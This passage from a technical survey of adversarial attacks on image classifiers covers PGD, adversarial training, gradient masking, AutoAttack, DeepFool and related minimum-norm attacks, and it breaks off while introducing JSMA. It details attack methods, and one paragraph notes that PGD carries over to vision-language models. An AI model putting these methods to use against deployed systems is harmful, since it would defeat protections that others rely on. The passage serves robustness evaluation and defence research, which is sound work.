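
### Do the perturbations survive a photograph?

All these results assume that the attacker can feed exact pixel values to the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues tested attacks on images that reach the classifier through a camera. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a hand-held phone in normal indoor lighting, and used printed QR codes to crop each image automatically. They then gave the cropped photographs to the same Inception v3 network for which they had built the perturbations. They did not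 adjust the attacks for the printer or the camera.

For each attack and each ε, they chose 102 images at random. They measured how often photographing undid a successful attack, meaning one where the network classified the clean image correctly and the digital adversarial image wrongly. The table gives the results at ε = 16.

| Attack | Accuracy on digital images | Accuracy on photographs | Successes undone |
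|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the order of the attacks, and the least-likely-class method went from by far the strongest to the weakest. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. The size of the perturbation may also matter, because FGSM moves almost every value by the full ε and the iterative methods often do not. Smaller FGSM perturbations also survived less well, and photographing undid 61.1% of FGSM's successes at ε = 2.

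A second test supports the first explanation. The researchers selected images on which the digital attack had succeeded and the network was at least 80% confident in its prediction. As expected, these clear successes survived more often for FGSM, and the camera undid only 5.1% of them. But it undid 60.0% for BIM and 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. The high confidence seems to have come from the same fine adjustments that the camera destroyed.

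The weakness comes from leaving the camera out of the attack, so an attack that takes small steps can avoid it. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the experiment with six images, five of which a ResNet-50 network classified correctly when clean. After ordinary 12-step PGD at ε = 4, the network classified none of the digital images correctly, but three of the printed ones. They then printed and photographed the images at every step, computed the loss from the photograph, and used the gradient as if the printer and camera had changed nothing. After this version, the network classified none of the printed images correctly, but three of the digital ones. Six images are too few for precise rates, but the reversal shows that an iterative attack adapts to whatever pipeline supplies its loss.

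### What PGD adds

Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard dense attack in 2017. After each step, PGD projects the perturbation onto the allowed set by moving it to the nearest point that satisfies the budget. Under an ℓ∞ limit, clipping each entry gives the nearest point, so ℓ∞ PGD uses the same update as BIM. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and scales the perturbation down to length ε if it is longer. For example, with ε = 1, a perturbation of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The sparse attacks PGD0 and Sparse-PGD follow the same scheme but use a projection that limits the number of changed pixels.

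In practice, BIM and PGD differ mainly in their starting point. BIM starts from the original image x, whereas PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. An attacker can also restart PGD from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. This helps when the loss has several peaks. Suppose the loss rises gently to the right of x, but to the left it dips slightly before climbing to a much higher peak. BIM always goes right and misses the higher peak, which PGD can reach from a random start beyond the dip.

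Papers use the names BIM and PGD inconsistently. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) credits the PGD attack to both groups and allows either starting point. Results labelled "PGD" may therefore come from BIM, and the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts describe an attack better than its name does.

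The number of steps and restarts matters even for a robust network. Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3. It classified 95.6% of images correctly under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 91.8% under 100 steps. With 100 steps and 20 restarts, accuracy fell to 89.3%.

### Training as a min-max problem

The two groups also had different purposes. Kurakin and colleagues wanted a better way to make adversarial images, while Mądry and colleagues wanted to train networks that resist every perturbation within a budget. They wrote this goal as a single problem,

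min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, y is the true class of x, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack. The outer minimisation is training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst perturbation.

If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed perturbation can change its class. But this guarantee requires the true maximum, and an attack only gives a lower bound on it. FGSM training solves a linear approximation of the inner problem, which is why it can lead to label leaking or catastrophic overfitting. PGD training gets closer to the true maximum by running several attack steps on each batch of images, then updating the weights on the perturbed images.

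The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth, because the gradient at that maximum then gives a descent direction for the outer problem. PGD finds only approximate maxima, and networks with ReLUs are not smooth everywhere, so the theorem motivates the update but does not prove that it works. In the experiments, the loss on adversarial images did fall steadily.

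For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. The resulting network had these accuracies:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Robustness also required a large network. Some small networks trained against PGD learned only to predict the same class for every image.

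The network's true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, since a better attack could only lower the measured accuracy. How close its figures are to the true values depends on how well PGD solves the inner problem.

### Is PGD a universal first-order adversary?

Gradient steps on the inner problem may stop at a poor local peak, because the loss of a deep network can have many. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the losses at those peaks were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This held for both normally trained and PGD-trained networks.

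Madry et al. conjectured from their experiments that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find inputs with much higher loss. A network that resists PGD should then resist all such attacks. They accepted that isolated points with higher loss might exist but argued that gradient methods would struggle to find them.

The conjecture is broader than the evidence for it. The published histograms cover five example images, and the researchers tested only their own networks. All 100,000 runs for an image used the same loss and the same kind of step, so a fault in either would affect every run. Close agreement among the runs shows that further restarts would add little, but it doesn't rule out a better gradient attack with a different design, and later work found three situations in which one does better.

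### Wrong step size, too few restarts

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training penalties that encourage a network to give similar logits to pairs of images. The method in the title pairs each image with its adversarial counterpart. They reported that it raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Another version needs less computation because it pairs only clean images, and a related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits.

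*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) retested these defences with other PGD settings. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3.

| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of about 0.2 | The same with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
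| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses the usual settings for MNIST. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.4, while the allowed range from −0.3 to 0.3 is 0.6 wide, so a value that starts near one edge can't reach the other. Larger steps removed that limit and helped the attack get past small bumps in the loss. In networks whose training had distorted the loss surface, the loss for some images rose enough only from a good starting point, which is the opposite of the pattern in Mądry and colleagues' histograms.

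The PGD-trained network lost only about seven points under the same treatment. Adversarial logit pairing kept a small advantage over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. But on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, stronger PGD cut the accuracy of a model released by Kannan and colleagues from 31.8% to 3.6%.

### A loss with no gradient

PGD normally maximises cross-entropy, which can fail even on a network that is easy to fool. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the true class a probability of 0.67. If the network multiplies all its logits by 1,000, every prediction stays the same, but the probabilities of the two wrong classes become so small that a computer rounds them to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is a sum of terms weighted by how far each probability is from its ideal value. Those weights are now all zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD does not move.

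Croce and Hein found something close to this in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly every gradient entry was zero, and a strong attack using the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD effective again.

An attack can instead minimize the margin, the true logit minus the largest other logit. Its gradient does not fade as the network grows more confident, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which is minus the margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, it equals −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 1,000 does not change it. The DLR is positive when the network misclassifies the input.

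### Gradient masking

The vanishing gradient is one form of gradient masking, which also explains much of the apparent robustness of FGSM-trained networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the original papers had set.

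They found three causes, each with its own remedy. Some defences include an operation with no usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans the image. An attacker can run the filter normally in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, a technique Xu and colleagues later used for the printer and camera. Other defences change the image or the network at random, so a single gradient is of little use to the attacker. Averaging the gradients over many random draws restores a useful direction. A third group runs a long optimisation inside the classifier, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can avoid this by searching over a different set of variables.

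PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy under attack at 47% on CIFAR-10 and did not dispute the original claims.

They also listed five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not succeed on every image.
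- Random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

The third sign appears in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on voting ballots. With ε = 255/255, an attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should be zero. An iterative attack with momentum still left one network with 16% accuracy, and PGD with cross-entropy had the same problem.

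Passing all five checks does not prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected to the growing use of the list as a sufficient test, because some cases of masking show none of the signs. Masking can also occur without an obviously suspicious component. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable networks.

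These cases show that the conjecture does not hold for all networks. Attacks with a larger step, a different loss or an averaged gradient each find perturbations that standard PGD misses, although they too use only first-order information.

### APGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to remove the need to choose a step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and blends each step with a quarter of the previous movement. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point so far. With 100 steps, the first checkpoints come after steps 22, 41 and 57, and later ones are closer together.

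The two-entry example shows why this helps. With steps of 0.15, δ₁ jumped between 0 and 0.15, and the best value of L was 0.3375. Going back to δ₁ = 0.15 and halving the step gives δ₁ = 0.075 and raises L to about 0.347. Halving the step again raises L to about 0.349, close to the maximum of 0.35.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended networks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the version of PGD that most often did best. With the DLR loss, the averages fell to 48.53% and 50.47%. On these networks, changing the loss lowered accuracy more than adapting the step size did.

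No single attack was reliable everywhere, so they combined four into AutoAttack:

- APGD on cross-entropy
- APGD on a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that uses gradients of the logits
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and needs no gradients

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. The attacks use the same settings for every network, so researchers can't accidentally or deliberately choose settings that make their own defence look stronger than it is.

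The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the network that Mądry and colleagues released and for three other defences, by Atzmon and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Xiao and colleagues. The perturbation budget is 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Previously reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
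| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On Xiao's network, FAB failed completely and the attack that doesn't use gradients did best, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. On Wang and Zhang's network, accuracy was lower under the combined attacks than under any single one because the attacks succeeded on different images. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 networks with no random component, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them.

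On the network that inspired the conjecture, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point, and AutoAttack lowered the earlier accuracy figure by only three points. PGD comes close to universal on networks trained against it. But on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for both versions of APGD. The conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, so this is not a counterexample, but it shows that the gradient attacks missed more damaging perturbations.

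### Current practice

AutoAttack is now the usual test of robustness to dense ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers. Plain PGD remains common for smaller studies and diagnosis. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) varies PGD from 1 to 200 steps and ε from 2/255 to 64/255 to check that accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger.

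Some researchers shorten AutoAttack to save time, which makes their figures slightly too favourable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses 40 steps instead of 100, and reports accuracies about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's. The difference is harmless when all the networks are compared under the same shortened test, but it could change the order of closely ranked methods if one figure came from the full version.

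A smooth, consistent climb in PGD's loss, like the one Mądry and colleagues observed, is weak evidence of how robust a network is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD on small networks trained to classify pictures of clothing. Average loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first error distinguished these networks better.

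How an attack is implemented can matter as much as which attack is chosen. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise tests of 102 attack implementations on nine networks. They score each by how closely it matches the best result that any of the attacks achieved across a range of budgets. APGD was among the best, scoring 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one code library, but it scored 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the loss function, so a defence could look strong merely because its designers tested it with a weak implementation.

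Even a correct run of AutoAttack can give a false result, because its fixed settings can't adapt to an unusual defence. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a classifier that combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. On 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, their successive attacks gave these accuracies:

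| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

The attack that lowered accuracy furthest beyond AutoAttack's result used a copy of the classifier in which a simple average replaced the defence's unusual rule for combining predictions. The researchers built perturbations on this copy and then tested them on the real classifier. They included Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack and recommended it in 2020 as a minimum test for new defences. This case shows why a designer also needs attacks tailored to the defence.

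Attack code can also contain errors. In an earlier version of the same study, the team ran several attack stages and projected each stage's output onto the budget around the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so after k stages the perturbation could be k times the budget. The team corrected the results and recommended saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

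PGD also works on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text. The attack can still compute a gradient with respect to the image, so the update and projection stay the same. Only the loss has to change, to one based on the model's response instead of a class label. Success is harder to measure than with a classifier, whose output either matches the label or doesn't, because a response can be wrong or harmful in many ways. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that fewer independent teams will retest published defences, because large language models are expensive to run and current attacks on them are inefficient. Such retesting exposed more than 50 faulty defences in earlier research.

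## How does DeepFool find a small perturbation?

Unlike FGSM, BIM and PGD, DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2015, doesn't use a perturbation budget. It estimates the location of the nearest decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie for the largest logit, and moves the image just across it. The length of each perturbation also estimates the network's robustness at that image. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that DeepFool works only as an untargeted attack, so the attacker can't choose which wrong class the network predicts.

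### Projecting onto a flat boundary

Take a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = w·x + b, whose boundary is the set of points where f is zero. Adding r to x changes f by w·r, so r reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). Any part of r at right angles to w adds length without changing f. The shortest r is therefore a multiple of w, and solving for that multiple gives

r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂².

Its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary from the first section.

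### Repeating the projection

A deep network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool uses the gradient of f at the current point in place of w, projects, and then repeats the calculation from the new point:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².

When the input is a single number, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, if f(x) = x² − 1 and the search starts from x = 2, the nearest boundary is at x = 1.

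| Step | x before | f(x) | Slope | x after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 1.025 |
| 3 | 1.025 | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 1.0003 |

The steps shrink quickly, but x never crosses 1 and the predicted class stays the same, because the curve bends upwards and each tangent line reaches zero slightly before the curve does. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02 in the original experiments. After three steps the perturbation is −0.9997 and the enlarged version is −1.0197, which puts x at 0.980, where f is negative. Enlarging after two steps would have left x at 1.0055, still on the original side. An implementation must test the enlarged perturbation after each step or limit the number of steps. Otherwise, the loop would not end on a function like this one.

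### Choosing among several classes

With more than two classes, a separate boundary lies between the current class and each of the others. DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with class k by taking the absolute difference between the logits of class k and the current class, then dividing it by the length of the gradient of that difference. It projects onto the boundary with the smallest estimated distance.

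The boundary that DeepFool estimates to be nearest may not be the one with the runner-up class. Suppose the current class has a logit of 5, class A has 4 and class B has 2. If the gradient of the logit difference from the current class has length 0.5 for A and 3 for B, the estimated distances are 1/0.5 = 2 for A and 3/3 = 1 for B. DeepFool therefore moves the input toward the boundary with B, even though A has the higher logit. It repeats the comparison at every step, so the target class can change.

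DeepFool computes a gradient for every class it compares, so each step takes much more computation on ImageNet's 1,000 classes than on CIFAR-10's ten. The CleverHans version lets the user limit how many classes DeepFool tests.

### Other norms

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also gave a version for other ℓp norms. If f′ is the logit difference for a class and w′ is its gradient, DeepFool chooses the class with the smallest |f′|/‖w′‖q, where ℓq is the dual of ℓp. It then changes each input value by

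(|f′| / ‖w′‖q^q) · |w′ᵢ|^(q − 1) · sign(w′ᵢ).

With q = 2 this is the projection above. For ℓ∞, where q = 1, every value moves by |f′|/‖w′‖₁ in the direction given by the sign of its entry in w′. This looks like an FGSM step, except that the length comes from the estimated distance to the boundary instead of being chosen by the attacker. The later attack SparseFool builds on DeepFool to find sparse perturbations.

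### The 2015 comparison with FGSM and L-BFGS

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks and divided each perturbation's ℓ2 length by the image's. The last two columns give the average size of FGSM's perturbations relative to DeepFool's, in ℓ2 and in a separate ℓ∞ test.

| Network | DeepFool, ℓ2 | FGSM, ℓ2 | Ratio in ℓ2 | Ratio in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
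| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.39 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.13 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 13 | – |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 25 | – |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, it took 800 milliseconds per image on a GPU, compared with 80 for FGSM. On the MNIST LeNet, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds on a laptop and FGSM took 20. L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds, and its perturbations were about a quarter larger than DeepFool's. DeepFool was thus the first attack fast enough to be a practical way of finding small perturbations on ImageNet networks.

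One reason the ℓ2 ratios exaggerate DeepFool's lead over FGSM is that FGSM limits its perturbations in ℓ∞, not ℓ2. Measuring both attacks in ℓ∞, with the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool, cuts the ratio to between two and three. That test left out the ImageNet networks, so we can't tell from these results how much of the 25-fold gap on GoogLeNet would remain in ℓ∞.

The other reason, which also affects the ℓ∞ figures, is that the researchers gave FGSM one ε per network, the smallest that fooled it on 90% of the images, while DeepFool fitted its perturbation to each image. Suppose ten images need perturbations of size 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A method that finds the right size for each image averages 5.5, but a single ε that fools nine of them has to be 9. FGSM would look 1.6 times worse even if its direction were perfect. A fairer test would search for the smallest successful ε on each image. This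 would take little compute, because FGSM's direction doesn't depend on ε, so each trial needs only a forward pass.

On some datasets, the researchers could not make FGSM fool a network on every image, however large they made ε.

### Training on DeepFool images

The same researchers asked whether smaller perturbations make better training material. They took the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and trained each for five more epochs on perturbed images only, using either DeepFool or FGSM to make them. DeepFool images raised the measured robustness of the MNIST networks by about 50% and that of the Network in Network model by about 40%. FGSM images could lower it. They also raised the error on clean test images:

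| Network | Extra training on clean images | On DeepFool images | On FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The DeepFool paper's explanation is that FGSM's perturbations were too large. A big enough change can turn a handwritten 1 into something a person would read as a 7, and a network that trains on this image with the label 1 learns something false. The paper tested this explanation by stretching DeepFool's perturbations to two and three times their length before training, and the gain in robustness shrank or turned into a loss. This supports size as the cause, since the direction of the perturbations stayed the same.

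The result does not show that FGSM training is always harmful. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported a lower error on clean MNIST images after training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained only on perturbed images and reused the same set for all five epochs, so the perturbations were not updated as the network changed.

They also measured robustness with DeepFool, which can greatly overestimate the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, its accuracy was 93.1% under DeepFool but 69.9% under DDN, the attack that Rony and colleagues proposed. Some of the robustness gain reported in 2015 may therefore have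 come from DeepFool failing to find smaller perturbations.

Later evidence better supports the idea of training on the nearest adversarial images. Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on DDN images recomputed at every training step. Under the best of three attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it classified 67.6% of images correctly, compared with 56.1% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison favours the DDN network because the Mądry network was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

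### Why the perturbation is not the smallest

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described DeepFool as a greedy method with no guarantee of reaching the minimum. For example, it finds a longer perturbation than necessary when f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − x₁² and the starting point is (1, 3), where f is 2 and the gradient is (−2, 1). One projection leads to (1.8, 2.6), where f is −0.64. The class has changed, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation of length 0.894 (before the 2% enlargement). The nearest boundary point is about (1.67, 2.80), which is 0.702 from the starting point.

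Most of the excess comes from stopping well beyond the boundary. Going back along the same line until f is zero would reduce the perturbation's length to 0.713. The rest of the excess comes from the perturbation's direction. The shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, but DeepFool took its direction from the gradient at the starting point, which points a different way from the gradient at the boundary.

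In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found both errors in real networks. They gradually shortened DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. If the perturbations had been minimal, the slightest shortening would have restored the original class, but the share of fooled images fell sharply only at about 90% of full length. They also computed the cosine similarity between each perturbation and the gradient at the point it reached, which should be close to 1 for a minimal perturbation. It was 0.89 on a small LeNet but 0.14 on the much deeper ResNet-18. DeepFool's linear approximation worked well on the kind of network common in 2015 but poorly on the networks that followed.

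The box constraint adds a further error because DeepFool projects as if pixel values had no limits and clips the result afterwards. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, replaced this with an exact calculation. For example, let f = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7 and start from (0.1, 0.9). DeepFool's projection is (−0.05, 0.75), which clipping turns into (0, 0.75), short of the boundary. The closest valid boundary point is (0, 0.7). Finding such a point requires little more than sorting the input values, which takes far less computation than a pass through a deep network.

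### DDN and FMN adjust the budget as they go

DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), the attack by Rony and colleagues, looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation with steps like those of PGD. Each step moves along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, then rescales the perturbation to a length ε. DDN reduces ε by 5% if the current image fools the network and increases it by 5% otherwise. The image therefore keeps crossing the boundary, and the gradient steps turn it towards places where the boundary is closer. Unlike DeepFool, DDN keeps looking for smaller perturbations after its first success, and it returns the smallest successful one it has found.

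With 100 steps, DDN fooled an MNIST network on every image, while DeepFool succeeded on 75.4%. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, DeepFool left a large CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training at 38.3% accuracy, while a longer run of DDN reduced its accuracy to 0.1%.

DeepFool did better than DDN on an ImageNet network, with a median perturbation of 0.27 compared with 0.32, and it used 41 gradients instead of 100. Part of the difference may arise because DDN rounded its images to 8-bit values at every step. If a perturbation of length 0.27 spreads evenly over the 268,203 values of an image, each value changes by about 0.0005, and rounding erases any change below about 0.002.

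*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN. Rescaling every perturbation to exactly ε works poorly in other norms, especially the sparse ones, so FMN only projects perturbations that exceed ε. For ℓ0, it keeps the ε largest entries and sets the others to zero. It also replaces cross-entropy with the margin. Until it first succeeds, FMN sets ε to the perturbation's current size plus an estimate of the distance to the boundary, which it computes with DeepFool's formula. After that, it raises and lowers ε by percentages that shrink over time.

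FMN often came within 10% of its final result after 10 to 30 queries, although it sometimes needed several hundred on the most resistant MNIST network. In ℓ2 it performed about as well as DDN, and its clearest gains were in ℓ1. *HO-FMN* (2024) automatically searches for FMN's settings.

### FAB and SuperDeepFool correct the projection

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which later became part of AutoAttack, stays closer to DeepFool's method. Croce and Hein pointed out that nothing in DeepFool's steps keeps the image near the original, because each projection starts where the last one ended. FAB projects both the current image and the original onto the same estimated boundary and takes a weighted average of the two projections. The average also lies on the estimated boundary but is closer to the original than the current image's projection is. The original's projection gets a weight of at most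 0.1 on small images, because the estimate is accurate only near the current image.

When FAB finds an image that fools the network, it moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues. At the end, a short search along the line to the original shrinks the perturbation further. The attacker can also restart FAB from random points. Across 30 combinations of network and ℓ2 budget on MNIST and CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 36.4% under FAB with 10 restarts and 35.6% with 100. A test on one MNIST network in ℓ∞ showed that each addition helped.

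FAB also avoids the vanishing gradient that can stop PGD when logits are very large. Scaling the logits multiplies the logit difference and its gradient by the same factor, which cancels in FAB's projection, as it does in DeepFool's. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 90.2%, while FAB lowered it to 0.3%.

SuperDeepFool adds one calculation to DeepFool. It runs DeepFool until the class changes, computes the gradient of the logit difference at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along this gradient. This makes the perturbation shorter and closer to perpendicular to the boundary. If the shorter perturbation no longer fools the network, DeepFool runs again from the new point. The table shows results on two ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet.

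| Attack | Standard training, median ℓ2 | Gradients | Adversarial training, median ℓ2 | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |

On the standard network, SuperDeepFool finds perturbations less than a third as long as DeepFool's but computes about 60% more gradients. Its main advantage over FAB and FMN is that it needs less computation, since all three find perturbations of nearly the same size. DDN does much better than DeepFool here, but Rony and colleagues reported the opposite for a different network on ImageNet.

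All these figures come from the attacks' own designers. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) warn in *AttackBench* that papers on new attacks tend to compare them with older ones under different settings and computing budgets, which can bias the results.

Each of these attacks gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, because a shorter perturbation may exist that it did not find. Running several attacks and keeping the shortest perturbation for each image can lower that limit but never raise it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) bases its robustness tests on such combinations.

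DeepFool is still useful when a quick estimate is enough. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies it to images that a detector has flagged as adversarial. Such an image often lies just beyond the boundary of its true class, so a second small perturbation that moves it across the nearest boundary may restore the correct label.

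## How do JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack choose what to change?

JSMA is always sparse, but of the three Carlini-Wagner attacks (ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0), only the ℓ0 version is, although JSMA and Carlini-Wagner are often grouped together as the sparse alternatives to FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, the library includes only the ℓ2 version, so a "Carlini-Wagner" result from CleverHans v2.1.0 comes from a dense attack.

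JSMA and all three Carlini-Wagner attacks are targeted, so the attacker first picks the wrong class they want the network to output. JSMA then starts from the original image and changes pixels two at a time. The ℓ0 Carlini-Wagner attack instead starts from a dense perturbation and removes pixels from it.

### JSMA's saliency map

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) bases JSMA on the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. For an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels and ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries. FGSM and PGD use the gradient of a single loss, which combines the classes into one number per pixel. Because the Jacobian has a separate entry for each class, the attacker can see how each pixel affects the target class and how it affects the others.

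For input value i, let aᵢ be the derivative of the target class's score and bᵢ the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' scores. The saliency score is

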